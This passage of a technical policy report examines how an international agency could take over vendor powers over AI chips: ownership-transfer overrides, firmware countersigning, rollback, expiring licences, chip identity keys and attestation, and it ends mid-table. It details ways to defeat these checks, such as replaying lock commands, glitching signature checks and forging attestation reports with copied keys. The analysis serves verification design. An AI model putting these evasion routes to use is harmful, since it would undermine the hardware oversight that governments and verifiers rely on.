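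The override is therefore most dangerous when the vendor and the operator answer to the same government. The United States, for example, could order both NVIDIA and an American cloud company to release chips from the agency. For chips in China, the override would need cooperation between an American vendor and a Chinese operator, or an attacker who had broken into the operator's management controllers.

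The agency might not notice an override if the company later restored the agency's keys. According to Hillier and Zhang, the lock command's signature covers the two owner keys and the unlocking method, but no random value from the chip. The company could therefore save the agency's lock command, carry out an override, run unapproved firmware for a month, then reinstall the agency's public keys and resend the command. The chip would again report the agency's keys. In Caliptra, the fuse count would be two higher, but the recommended report entries do not include the count. An agency should require it, along with reports frequent enough to reveal a month-long gap. A chip maker could also prevent this replay by adding a fresh challenge to the lock command, as the unlock command already allows.

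Vendors can give up the override. Under Hillier and Zhang's protocol, they can choose to let owners disable it when installing the lock key. In Caliptra, the override is permanently off if the fuse field for the vendor's recovery key is blank. Without the override, an agency that lost its lock key could never pass the chips to a successor, and a chip whose flash record was damaged would stop working unless someone had a backup copy. For chips in a maker state, an agency would probably have to accept these risks, since a rival state would have little reason to trust a lock that the vendor could open. The agency could reduce the risk from damaged records by keeping backup copies in several countries. The copies would not let anyone take over a chip, because the chip still checks them against its own secret.

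### Resetting the minimum firmware version

Rollback protection stops a chip from returning to old firmware with known flaws. In Device Ownership Transfer, the chip stores a minimum security version and rejects any firmware below it. Hillier and Zhang treat this minimum as the owner's choice, so the chip resets it to the vendor's baseline when ownership changes. They chose this design because owners may have different policies and because it lets the vendor handle all repairs the same way.

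Suppose NVIDIA fixed a flaw in version 3 of a chip's firmware by releasing version 4, and the company then set the minimum version to 4. If the vendor's baseline were 1, unlocking the chip for the agency would make version 3 acceptable again until the agency's keys were in place. During this gap, the company or its government could start version 3 and use the flaw to get inside the chip's protected code. If NVIDIA had separately revoked version 3 in fuses, the reset should not bring it back. Otherwise, the agency should have its own people supervise the gap, or at least keep it short.

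The agency's code key prevents this for firmware the agency has never signed, such as version 3, which would lack its countersignature. The key does not help if the agency has signed a version that turns out to be flawed. If the agency approved version 5 and later replaced it with version 6, raising the minimum to 6 would block version 5, but an override would return the minimum to the baseline. The company could then reinstall the agency's keys with a minimum of its own choosing, because the install command is unsigned and the lock signature does not cover the minimum. Version 5 would then run because it has a valid signature from the agency.

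Changing the code key would not reliably fix this either. An override followed by the original lock command would bring back the original code key. A rotate command's signature covers only the new key, so the company could also resend an old rotate command to bring back an earlier code key without an override. A careful chip maker could correct these weaknesses in its own version of the published commands. An agency negotiating over such chips should ask for a fresh challenge in every signed command and the minimum version in every report.

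OpenTitan's draft design avoids part of this problem. The new owner signs a configuration that either sets the minimum for its own firmware or leaves the existing minimum unchanged, so the company cannot lower the minimum while installing the keys. The vendor still controls rollback for the stages that it signs.

### A handover with a trial period

Neither protocol allows a handover to be reversed for a limited time before it becomes final. In OpenTitan, a handover can't be reversed once the new owner activates the chip. In Device Ownership Transfer, the vendor can use the override at any time unless someone disables it. Two states that distrust each other might want an agency to run the chips for a few months before the old owner gives up its rights.

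Palmer and colleagues designed their method with this kind of case in mind. The device stores its current owner, its previous owner, a designated successor, and whether the previous owner can take the device back. Their example transfers a device from the Republic of Utopia to the People's Republic of Utopia, two fictional states they describe as mutually suspicious. The Republic signs a command naming the People's Republic as successor, and the device rejects anyone else. If the transfer is reversible, both states effectively control the device until the People's Republic completes the transfer, and the Republic can cancel. The People's Republic then accepts ownership with its own new key and erases the Republic's key from the record. The researchers mark the irreversible steps as events for outside auditors, since each one settles who controls the device.

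In another version, the states pass the device through a service key that both hold. This is useful when the successor has not yet chosen its final key, but it is weaker because either state can claim the device while it is under the shared key with no named successor. The researchers concede that any promise not to take the device back is only a matter of policy. A treaty should use the version with a named successor, even though the agency would need to have its keys ready earlier.

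The method is limited as evidence because the paper is a tutorial on a technique that IBM patented, and the exchange between the two Utopias is an illustration, not a deployment. However, the method needs little storage, under 6 kilobytes even with full certificates, and the researchers say that it extends to commands that need several signatures. A vendor could build it into the owner-key firmware of a future chip, but chips already in use would need a vendor-signed update.

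## Could an international body take over or share the signing of firmware?

Device Ownership Transfer makes a chip check two signatures on its firmware, the vendor's and the owner's. Alternatively, an agency could become the only signer in place of the vendor, or the chip could accept a signature from either the agency or the vendor. The choice determines who can install bad firmware and who can block good firmware.

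### Three rules for accepting firmware

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a general rule for future hardware that covers all three arrangements. The chip holds a list of n verification keys and a number k. It hashes the new firmware, counts how many different keys on the list have validly signed the hash, and accepts the firmware if the count reaches k. If the agency replaces the vendor, the list holds only the agency's key and k is 1. If the agency countersigns, the list holds both keys and k is 2. If either signature is enough, the list holds both keys and k is 1.

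| | Replacement | Countersignature | Either signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip accepts firmware signed by | the agency | the vendor and the agency | the vendor or the agency |
| Who can forge an update | the agency, or a thief with its key | only the two together, or a thief with both keys | either one alone, or a thief with either key |
| Who can block an update | the agency | either one alone | neither one alone |

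Forging here means getting chips to accept firmware without anyone else's agreement. Blocking means withholding a signature that the chips need.

If the agency replaced the vendor as the signer, it would gain all of the vendor's power over firmware, including the power to misuse it. A state that feared secret functions in NVIDIA's firmware would also have to fear them in firmware the agency signed. The agency would still need NVIDIA to write the updates, because nobody else knows the hardware well enough, and NVIDIA could delay a fix by not writing it.

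A countersignature protects against either party misusing its key, and against theft of one key. If MSI's firmware had needed a second signature from someone else, the ransomware group that leaked MSI's keys could not have approved firmware with those keys alone. However, either party can block an update that everyone else needs.

Letting chips accept either the vendor's or the agency's signature would not restrain the vendor, which could go on signing as before. It would help if the maker state ordered the vendor to stop supporting chips in a host state, because the agency could then sign security fixes for them, provided someone could write the fixes.

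In Petrie and Aarne's proposal, an accepted update can also change the list of signers and how many of them must sign. The agency could use this to hand control to a successor, but any group of signers large enough to approve an update could also remove the others.

### A countersignature in a product on sale

Intel already sells FPGAs that can require a second signature on firmware. The owner of a Stratix 10 can set it to load only firmware signed by both Intel and the owner (Intel, 2020). On the Agilex 7, this feature is off until a fuse labelled "Co-signed firmware" is burned. The owner changes one line in a text file, and Intel's programming tool burns the fuse.

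Intel's example commands for setting physical fuses and erasable virtual fuses differ by a single option. An agency would therefore have to confirm that the countersignature rule was set in physical fuses, because the operator could erase it from virtual fuses by switching the chip off.

To countersign, the owner copies the finished firmware package from Intel's software and signs it using the commands in Intel's *Co-Signing SDM Firmware*. The signing tool unpacks the package, signs each file with the owner's key and repacks them. The signed package has separate places for the two parties' signatures, with the first reserved for Intel. Each party also has its own cancellation numbers, which let it retire its signatures on older firmware. An agency in the owner's position could therefore block a version that it had approved and later found to be flawed, without waiting for Intel. Under Device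 Ownership Transfer, by contrast, a vendor override could make such a version acceptable again.

Intel's design shows that a chip maker can build this rule into its products and sell them, but Intel has done so for customers who want control over their own equipment and hold the second key themselves. An agency would hold the second key to a chip in someone else's building, whose operator might not have wanted the fuse burned.

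### Installing the rule with a last update from the vendor

Most chips already sold probably have no such fuse. The vendor could instead write the new rule into their firmware and sign it with its existing key. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) uses this method to put a regulator's verification key on the H100. The key is part of the firmware file, so the vendor's signature protects it. The same method would work for a key that checks later firmware.

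Suppose version 6 is NVIDIA's current firmware for a chip, and version 7 adds the agency's key and a rule that later updates need the agency's signature. After the operator installs version 7, the unchanged boot ROM still accepts anything NVIDIA has signed, including version 6. The operator could therefore remove the rule by reinstalling a saved copy of version 6.

Rollback protection closes this gap, provided that the chip's minimum version number can only go up. Once version 7 runs properly, the operator raises the number to 7, and the chip then rejects version 6. Petrie would have the factory raise the number on new chips and ask the owners of older ones to do so themselves. He says a regulator should check the number through attestation, since an owner could install the new firmware without raising the number. If the H100's attestation report doesn't include the number, new firmware might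 be able to add it.

Petrie concludes that the H100 probably has the features he needs because NVIDIA's product brief mentions rollback protection, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. The sentence he quotes attributes the protection to a "CEC device" that checks the firmware stored on the board before the GPU starts. This appears to be the separate controller found on some H100 boards, so an operator who could bypass the controller might also bypass the protection. The driver sends the GSP's firmware from the host computer, not from that storage. The GPU probably has some protection of its own, since its reports include fuse settings for revoked firmware, but NVIDIA's public documents do not establish which firmware images it covers.

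Even perfect rollback protection would not stop NVIDIA from signing a version 8 without the agency's key, which the boot ROM would accept because 8 is higher than 7. NVIDIA would need an operator to install it, which would be a real obstacle in a rival state but a small one in its own country. The same goes for anyone who stole NVIDIA's signing key or bribed an employee who could use it. If NVIDIA had released a version 9 with an unintended security hole, a chip whose minimum was still 7 would accept it indefinitely, and an attacker could use the hole to get around the rule.

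NVIDIA also could not prove that it has not secretly signed a version 8. Petrie and Aarne point out that it is easy to show that something was signed, but that proving it was never signed would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the key. A rival state would therefore have to watch for version 8's hash, which would appear in trustworthy reports, but only from chips that still send them. If the chip has reserve keys, the agency can get a stronger guarantee by taking over one of them and having the vendor's keys revoked in fuses. Otherwise, it has to rely on the vendor's promise not to sign another update, with some means of detecting a breach.

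A state that has the chips could also attack the signature check directly. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which someone replaces the firmware and briefly disturbs the chip's supply voltage as it checks the signature. A chip without protection against this can then accept the replacement firmware. Adding the agency as a signer would not help, because the attack doesn't need anyone's signature.

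Petrie estimated that a rough version of his firmware would take three months to write and a more robust version six months. He thought it would probably be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA added to some GPUs in 2021, since the chip would not have to recognise what it was computing. He made the estimate without access to NVIDIA's designs, and it covers writing the code more than distributing it. For chips already sold, he suggested requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easier export approval for future purchases. These incentives work on customers who expect to buy more American chips, but would have little effect on a state that the United States had already cut off.

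### What the agency would need in order to review firmware

Intel's countersigning procedure gives the owner a finished package without source code. An agency could sign NVIDIA's updates in the same way. NVIDIA could then no longer slip special firmware onto a few chips in one country, because every version would have to pass through the agency, which could keep a public record of the hashes. A thief with NVIDIA's key would also have to deceive the agency or steal its key as well. But the agency would not know what the firmware did, and if NVIDIA put a hidden function in an ordinary release, the agency would approve it for everyone.

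To find out what the firmware does, an international body would first need the source code, the text that programmers write and a compiler turns into a file the chip can run. NVIDIA publishes little of it. According to Gu, Stephen and colleagues' *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an earlier paper by the IBM and Ohio State team, the driver's kernel module is the only open-source component of the H100's confidential-computing system. The paper's account of the other components relies on inference, and the body couldn't responsibly sign code on that basis.

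Reviewing the source code would not be enough, because the vendor could show the agency one program and submit another for signature. Reproducible builds prevent this. The vendor sets up its tools so that the same source code always produces an identical file. The agency then compiles the code itself and signs the vendor's file only if the two files' hashes match. It would also have to fix the compiler version and examine the compiler, since a tampered one could add code that appears nowhere in the source.

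Qualified reviewers would be harder to find than the files. They would need to understand the chip's undocumented registers as well as its code, and most people who understand both work for the vendor. They would have to look for a deliberate flaw that resembles an ordinary mistake, such as one missing check in a long program. Petrie wants people with no connection to chip makers to audit his licensing firmware and attack it as a test, because the makers might care more about keeping costs low and not disturbing customers. Such independent review is easier for one small feature than for every release of everything the chip runs.

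An agency could reduce its work by reviewing only part of the firmware, but the H100's design makes it hard to decide which parts are safe to skip. The code that checks signatures is probably small, while the GSP's second firmware image is much larger. According to a description that Petrie and Aarne quote, the GSP "has full access to everything in the GPU", so a flaw in that image could undo a rule enforced elsewhere on the chip. For future chips, Petrie and Aarne propose a separate processor that is simple enough to audit and that a vendor could make open source without revealing how its GPU works.

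### Trade secrets and urgent fixes

Vendors would object to handing over source code, and their objection is stronger for some parts than others. The start-up and signature-checking code would be of little use to a competitor, and CHIPS Alliance and OpenTitan publish the equivalent for their own designs. The code that schedules work on the GPU is more valuable because it reflects how NVIDIA gets its performance. A possible compromise is a reading room at the vendor's premises, where reviewers study and compile the code on isolated machines and take away only the hash of the result, though they would still remember what they had read. If some reviewers came from China, the American government might object more strongly than NVIDIA.

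Delay is a more serious problem, since it can leave chips exposed to attack. Altera (2024), the company that took over Intel's FPGA business, published an advisory about a flaw in the security firmware of the Stratix 10 and Agilex 7 that might let an attacker stop the chips from working. The flaw scored 7.6 out of 10 for severity, and new firmware fixed it. An owner who had burned the countersignature fuse would have had to sign that firmware before installing it. A company that signs whatever the vendor sends can do this in minutes, but an agency that rebuilt the code and looked for hidden functions might take weeks, and the chips would stay exposed until it finished.

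Some of that time may be available before the flaw becomes public. Its catalogue number dates from 2023 and the advisory from May 2024, so Intel probably knew of it for months. An agency sworn to secrecy could review a fix during such a period. But its staff would then know about unrepaired flaws in chips around the world, and some staff might be on loan from governments whose intelligence services would want that information.

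Petrie and Aarne suggest that the number of signatures needed could depend on the kind of update, with a full firmware replacement needing more than a change to one setting within an agreed range. An agreement could apply the same idea to emergencies by letting the vendor release a fix alone, which the chip would stop accepting after 30 days unless the agency countersigned. A dishonest vendor could use this to remove a limit on training for a month. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much damage a month of unrestricted training could do.

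### Firmware and licences that run out

None of the three signing rules can make an operator install an update. If version 8 adds a limit on training, an operator can avoid it by staying on version 7. Several proposals deal with this by making the firmware, or the permission to use the chip, expire.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a design called flexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which monitors everything going in and out. If nobody installed a firmware update within a set time, for example three months, the guarantee processor would block the chip. A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), adds that each update would specify its own lifetime, which an onboard clock would track. Early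 versions might last only a month, so that the signers could replace faulty ones quickly. The clock would have to keep running whatever the operator did, because stopping it would prevent the firmware from expiring.

Ansari notes that one processor between the chip and the outside world is easier to protect physically but becomes a single point of failure. The guarantee processor is new hardware. For chips already sold, the nearest equivalent is Petrie's 2024 design, in which the vendor's firmware stops the chip unless it has a licence from a regulator. The licence is a small signed file containing the chip's identifier, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles. The chip checks the signature and identifier, confirms that the serial number is higher than any it has used, and counts down the allowance as it runs. When the count reaches zero, the chip stops and checks for another licence.

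Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in just under eight days. The chip also has to keep a record of the licences it has used, or the operator could load the same one again. Petrie suggests using spare fuses for this, but he guesses that there may be only tens or hundreds of spare bits. With 100 bits and one bit for each licence, a chip meant to last five years could use a new licence only about every 18 days. If there are no spare fuses, the chip could put a random number in each request and accept only a licence issued for that number. The regulator would then have to answer a request whenever a chip restarted. Operators might also hoard licences in case of a future shutdown, so Petrie would make them show that a chip had used its earlier licences before it got more.

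Licences can also force updates. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each licence states a minimum firmware version and a chip with older firmware cannot use it, so an operator could put off a new rule only until the current licence ran out. Licences can be delivered by any channel, including a disk carried by hand, so the scheme works for chips with no internet connection. Frequent renewal would be a burden for such sites, and Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, one-way devices that would let licences in but no data out.

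A later design puts the licence check in the silicon. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small circuits across a chip, each of which controls a minor but necessary function and stops it when its authorisation runs out. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the chip. Petrie calculates that 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of a chip the size of the H100. The authoriser's verification key would be fixed in the chip at manufacture so that nobody could set it wrongly later. That protection is also a drawback for a treaty, because nobody could transfer the power to license those chips to a different body after they were made. Petrie also acknowledges that the chips would be permanently disabled if every copy of the signing key were destroyed, and he recommends keeping backups in several places.

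### The power to withhold renewal

If the agency does nothing, chips keep running as they are under a countersignature rule but shut down under a renewal rule. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats this default shutdown as the main attraction of renewal, and describes licensing as a "pause button" that governments or international bodies could use on hardware already in data centres.

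If every member state had to sign each renewal, any one of them could disable the chips by refusing. *International Security Applications* describes a bad case in which one state has secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips. It could then refuse to sign anyone else's update, and its rivals' chips would lock while its own kept running. Even without cheating, a state could demand concessions in return for its signature as the deadline approached.

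The report proposes requiring more signatures to change the rules than to continue them. A new ruleset would need every signer, while a majority, or some other fraction, could extend the life of the existing firmware. This weakens the threat, but the fraction is hard to set. If one state could extend alone, it might agree in public to stricter firmware, secretly sign an extension of the old version, and run that in some of its data centres. The chips there could not detect that newer firmware existed. If there were three signers and an extension needed two, any two could block it until the third met their demands. Reports of each chip's firmware version would help, although a state could claim to have lost the chips that did not report. The report also suggests keeping each state's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs, which would expose a secret extension, but leaves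 the details to later research.

The same reasoning applies to licences, though here it is useful to accept approval from any one of several major states, a rule that is dangerous for firmware. A chip could then be shut down only if all of those states refused to license it. But each state could also keep licensing its own chips over the others' objections, so the licences would restrain only those outside the group.

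Chips could also fall back to a limited mode when their firmware expired. They might still run in small clusters, or run models the signers had already approved, so that a failed negotiation would not stop a hospital's software. This baseline would be hard to build in the first versions. It would also have to be irrevocable to reassure anyone, so the signers could not repair a flaw in it without the users' cooperation. Petrie and Aarne add that a generous baseline would leave little to govern, while a very low one would hardly differ from a shutdown.

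*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) raises a milder possibility, in which the verifier has "visibility but not veto power". For instance, a chip might need proof that the verifier had received its report, but not the verifier's approval of the contents. The verifier would then learn about violations and leave the response to governments.

*International Security Applications* argues that an agreement that only detects violations may be more stable than one that also locks the chips. If one side is caught cheating under a detection-only agreement, the other can abandon the limits at once. If the chips are locked, a state that had secretly prepared to break its locks could build up a lead while its rival was still working out how to open its own. The main exception would be a violation so fast and dangerous that a response after the fact would come too late, but the paper doubts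 that this is plausible at present.

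## Can a new authority vouch for a chip whose identity key the vendor made?

If an agreement leaves the response to governments, they need reports they can trust. A report from an H100 carries a signature that traces back to the chip's device identity key, and verifiers accept that key because NVIDIA has certified it. The agency could issue its own certificates instead. For chips already in use, certification is probably the easiest of NVIDIA's powers to take over, because it requires no new firmware or changes to the fuses. But the agency would be vouching for a key it did not make, and it could not find out whether someone had kept a copy.

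### How an H100 gets its identity

NVIDIA burns each H100's identity key into the chip's fuses in the factory. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, explains that the company destroys "all copies" of the private key during manufacture. The key therefore probably existed outside the chip for a while, since a chip that generated its own key would not need to release the private half. Perhaps a factory machine generated the key and sent it to the fuses. This is an inference from the phrase "all copies", because Nertney does not explain where NVIDIA generates the keys.

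NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* similarly states that Blackwell never exposes its fused key to software, firmware or the host system. This covers a chip in use, but not the equipment that wrote the fuses.

Anyone with a chip's identifier can download the identity key's certificate from NVIDIA. The identity key certifies the attestation key, which the chip recomputes at each full reset. The verifier sees only the resulting certificate, so it cannot check how the attestation key was made. Someone with a copy of the private identity key could therefore generate an attestation key on a laptop, certify it, and sign reports containing any measurements they liked. A 384-bit private key is 48 bytes, so the keys for a million chips would fit in 48 megabytes.

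### Certifying the key the chip already has

Suppose an inspector visits a data centre full of H100s. The inspector's computer sends each chip a nonce and gets back a signed report that includes it. The agency follows the certificates up to NVIDIA's root, checks the chip's identifier against delivery records, and then signs its own certificate for the same public key. From then on, its verifier accepts only reports whose certificates lead to the agency's root. The chip keeps signing as before, and it does not have to store the new certificate because the agency can keep it on file.

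Data-centre operators want much the same thing for their own reasons. The Open Compute Project, with contributors from AMD, Broadcom, Google and NVIDIA, has drafted a specification for adding a second authority's certificate to a device that already has one from its vendor. An operator with equipment from many vendors could then check all of it against a single root. The operator would also have some protection if an attacker broke into a vendor's certificate authority, because the attacker's fake devices would lack the operator's certificate.

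The drafters point out that the operator has to trust the vendor's certificates only when it issues its own. If the operator is an international agency, this also limits the power of the vendor's home country. If the United States ordered NVIDIA to revoke the certificates of chips in another country, the agency's verifier could ignore the order, provided the agency kept its own list of revoked certificates.

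A device normally requests a certificate by signing the request with the key it wants certified. The signature proves that the sender has the key, but not that the sender is a chip, so an operator could generate a key on a laptop and submit that. The draft therefore adds a second signature over the request, made with an attestation key that an authority has already endorsed, and a nonce from the certificate issuer. On a newly delivered chip, only the vendor has endorsed that key. Several sections of the draft are still unwritten, and it does not cover revocation.

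Some NVIDIA products can already hold certificates from a second authority. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the BlueField-3, a network chip, keeps NVIDIA's certificates in one slot and accepts a customer's in others. NVIDIA says the newer ConnectX-9 does the same. But NVIDIA (2026) also states that certificates from anyone else "are not supported" on its external roots of trust, which are separate controllers found on some H100 boards. For Caliptra, which is open source, CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots* gives guidance on adding certificates to devices after sale.

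An agency that keeps certificates on file could do without slots on the chip. Slots matter more if many parties want to check the same chip, because a chip with slots can give each party the certificate it needs.

### What a correct answer proves

NVIDIA's checking tool generates a random number of at least 128 bits for each report it requests. The chip signs this number together with its measurements, so an operator cannot reuse an old report. But the signature check does not show where the signing took place, so a laptop with a copy of the private key could also produce a report that passes.

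A harder question would not help, because the laptop can compute anything the chip can compute from its private key and public information. The inspector could instead test for something the laptop lacks, such as the speed to finish a very large calculation before a deadline. Passing would be good evidence that an accelerator did the calculation, but not that the key was inside it.

An operator with copies of the keys could cheat in two simple ways. It could move 1,000 declared chips to a secret site and have an ordinary server answer for them at the old one. Or it could leave the chips where they were, run forbidden firmware on them, and send reports of approved firmware to the agency. In both cases, the signatures and the agency's own certificates would be valid.

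A copy of the key is less useful to the vendor, because the vendor also has to get its forged reports to the agency in place of the chip's, and the operator controls that route. As with the vendor override in Device Ownership Transfer, the worst case is a vendor and an operator that answer to the same government. Chinese inspectors would therefore have more reason to worry about copied keys for chips in Texas than for chips in Shanghai.

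The Chinese government would still have some reason to worry about the chips in Shanghai. An American agency that had a chip's key and could tap the network might pose as that chip to a customer's machine and receive the customer's data. If it could intercept the international agency's challenges, it might also falsely report forbidden firmware on a compliant chip. The international agency should confirm such a report on site before accusing anyone.

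NVIDIA may well have destroyed every copy of the identity keys, as Nertney writes. It cannot prove this, for the same reason that it cannot prove it never signed a secret version of its firmware. The agency could send observers to the factory to watch how keys are made for future chips, but this would not help with chips already sold.

### A new key made inside the chip

If the chip generates a new key pair after sale and gives out only the public half, nobody at the factory can have copied the private key. But the agency still needs a way to know that the new public key came from the chip.

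TDX, a mode on Intel's server processors that protects a virtual machine from the company operating the server, has this problem. According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), an Intel-signed program on the processor generates a key pair for signing reports, and a second Intel-signed program checks that the request really comes from the first. The rest of the certificate chain leads to Intel. The reporting key is new, but anyone with a copy of the older key that certifies it could also certify a key of their own.

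Caliptra has a better arrangement, described in the Open Compute Project's draft. A Caliptra chip derives its first identity from a secret it has from the factory. It derives a second identity from the same secret plus "field entropy", random bits that the buyer can burn into fuses when the chip arrives. Someone who kept the factory secret, or extracted it during shipping, does not have these bits and cannot compute the second identity. If the agency certifies the second identity, a copy of the factory secret becomes useless for signing reports.

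When the agency issues the certificate, the chip's original identity has to vouch for its new one, so an operator with a copy of the factory secret could submit a key from its own laptop in place of the chip's. Inspectors could make this harder by disconnecting the machine from all networks and watching the whole procedure, though they would also have to check that nobody had hidden another computer inside it. The agency would then depend on the vendor's honesty only during the procedure, instead of for the life of the chip.

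If the agency supplies the random bits, it has a secret that it could lose. But a thief would also need the factory secret, so neither a careless agency nor a dishonest vendor could expose the key on its own. If the chip generates the bits itself, the agency has no secret to lose, but it has to trust the vendor-signed firmware that generates them.

Public accounts of the H100 do not mention anything like field entropy. Petrie guessed that the chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits, and an unguessable secret needs at least 128. NVIDIA could sign new firmware that generates a key at every start and has the identity key certify it, but, as in Intel's arrangement, trust in the new key would still depend on the identity key. The chip could also save a new key in the memory on its board, encrypted with a key derived from its fused secret, but anyone with a copy of that secret and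 access to the board could decrypt it. On the H100, then, a retained copy would probably remain a danger for as long as the chip is in use.

### What a new OpenTitan owner inherits

OpenTitan was designed for changes of owner, and its full recipe for keys is public. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* separates the vendor's identity, which the chip receives only at manufacture, from the owner's secrets and certificate, which can also come later, at a transfer in the field. The recipe itself is in OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*. It uses a one-way function, F, whose output is easy to compute from its inputs but reveals nothing useful about them. For the keys that sign reports, the chip applies F three times:

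1. Creator root key = F(root key, design secret, boot ROM hash, life-cycle and debug state, chip identifier, fuse hash)
2. Intermediate key = F(creator root key, creator seed, measurement of the vendor's firmware)
3. Owner key = F(intermediate key, owner seed, measurement of the owner's firmware and settings)

The chip then computes the owner's identity key from the result of step 3. The vendor writes the root key and the creator seed into the chip during manufacture, and builds the design secret into the circuits. The chip receives the owner seed only at the transfer.

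A dishonest vendor that kept the root key and the creator seed could compute steps 1 and 2 on its own computers, because it knows or can measure all the other inputs. It could not complete step 3 without the owner seed. Once a new owner's seed replaces the old one, neither the factory records nor the previous owner's seed is therefore enough to reproduce the chip's new identity key.

The new owner inherits everything below step 3, along with the code that handles the seed. OpenTitan hides the owner seed from the owner's software, but the boot ROM and the vendor-signed firmware stage can read it. The vendor could sign a version of that firmware that copies out the seed, and a cooperative operator could install it. Installing it would change the measurement in step 2, so the chip could no longer produce the old owner key. But if the vendor had kept its factory records, it could combine them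 with the copied seed and the old measurement to compute the old owner key, then sign reports as if the firmware had not changed.

To do this, the vendor would need both the factory records and the malicious update. An agency could block the update if it countersigned the vendor-signed stage as well as the owner's code, which is one reason for the same agency to control both firmware and identity.

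Tying keys to measurements also creates routine work. Any update to the vendor's stage or the owner's firmware gives the chip a different owner key, which the agency's old certificate does not cover. Updating 10,000 chips would therefore require 10,000 new certificates, unless the agency certified a lower identity and let the chip certify the rest. The Open Compute Project warns that if a chip goes back to its earlier firmware, it gets its earlier key back and the old certificate is valid again. An agency that retires flawed firmware therefore has to revoke the certificates tied to it. On the H100, the identity key stays the same through updates, so the agency would need to certify each chip only once.

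### A separate module with its own identity

The agency could also leave the GPU's key unchanged and rely on a second chip. Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that holds keys and signs reports on how the machine started. NVIDIA puts TPMs in the switch trays that connect its GPUs to one another, and according to NVIDIA (2026), each has keys certified by different companies. The TPM's manufacturer certifies an endorsement key, which can only decrypt, so a checker can test it by encrypting a random value that only the real TPM can recover. NVIDIA certifies a second key, which signs the reports.

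Here NVIDIA vouches for a key inside a chip that another company made, as the agency would with an H100. Both keys come from the same secret at the base of a hierarchy inside the TPM. If the TPM replaced that secret, it would have new keys that nobody could have copied at the factory, but neither company's certificate would match them. The agency would have to confirm that the TPM was genuine while the old certificates still worked, watch the replacement, and then certify the new key. After that, it would have to rely on its own inspectors' records instead of the manufacturer's certificate. The same tradeoff applies to any chip that lets its owner replace its first secret.

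The greater weakness of a separate module is that it attests only to its own measurements. In NVIDIA's GB200 switch systems, NVIDIA keeps the identity for each part in an external root of trust, an internal one or a TPM, and each signs only the measurements it creates. A TPM in a server could therefore report accurately on the server but provide no evidence about the GPU. An operator could also unplug a module and attach it to a different board.

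The external controller on some H100 boards is better placed, because it checks the GPU's first firmware before that firmware runs. But NVIDIA would have to start supporting other certificates on these controllers, which it now refuses to do. A module could also ask the GPU to prove itself with its fused identity key, but then the agency would again have to worry about copies of that key. Otherwise the module and GPU have to be linked physically, for example by the tamper-proof enclosure that Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose for flexHEG. For chips already installed, this would mean opening every server and sealing it again.

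### Keys extracted after sale

An attacker can also copy a key from a chip after it leaves the factory. The Hacker News (2025) reported in October that researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix had extracted cryptographic keys from Intel and AMD server processors. In some cases they obtained secret attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. They needed physical access to the machines but only cheap equipment. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix.

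The attestation keys came from the server's main processor, not from an NVIDIA chip. But NVIDIA's confidential computing depends on that processor, and the researchers showed that they could use the keys to run AI workloads without the protections the customer had been promised. The results don't show that anyone has extracted an H100's identity key, but they do show that an attacker may not need it to give false assurances about a GPU.

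Other teams have reached similar results. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* discusses an attack, disclosed a few weeks earlier, that yielded a signing key for an older Intel system. The researchers behind the attack used the key to join a test network that admitted machines based on their reports. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described using software alone to extract the root seed behind the endorsement key of an AMD server processor. A thief who has the seed can also compute any later key that the chip derives from it and public information, so an update that gives the chip a new key would not shut the thief out.

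An agency that certifies vendor-made identity keys has to plan for a host state that deliberately extracts them. The chips' makers mostly planned for an attacker like a cloud company, which would lose customers if caught. A government would have the chips in its own buildings, years to work on them, and more to gain. Attestation reports are good at showing that firmware is up to date, but up-to-date firmware would not rule out extraction.

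After the attack on the older Intel system, the researchers recommended requiring further permission instead of trusting anyone who presented a valid report. For an agency, this would mean certifying only chips at declared sites that inspectors can revisit, and letting the certificates expire unless inspectors return. Expiry would help catch a chip that had moved, but not a copied key if the copying had left no mark on the chip, because the inspector would find the right chip in the right place and renew its certificate.

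If the agency learned that someone had copied an H100's key, it could revoke the certificate but not change the key, which is fixed in the chip's fuses. The chip would still compute, but its reports could no longer be trusted, so the agency would have to replace it, seal it or monitor it by other means. A state whose chip had reported forbidden firmware could also claim that the vendor had kept a copy of the key, or that a foreign laboratory had extracted one, and the agency could not disprove either claim from the signature alone.

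## Who would judge the chips' reports once the vendor no longer does?

A state accused on the basis of a chip's report would want to know who judged the report and by what test. An agency could start judging H100 reports fairly quickly because NVIDIA has published its checking tools. It would have more trouble replacing the approved measurements and the certificate status, which NVIDIA produces itself.

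### Five roles

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has published a common vocabulary for attestation. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines five main roles. The document is informational, not a formal standard, but its terms help distinguish jobs that NVIDIA now combines.

| Role | Task | Today, for a customer using NVIDIA's services | With the agency as verifier |
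|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | reports on itself | the H100 | the H100 |
| Endorser | vouches for the attester's key | NVIDIA | NVIDIA, the agency or both |
| Reference-value provider | supplies approved measurements | NVIDIA | NVIDIA, unless the agency can produce its own |
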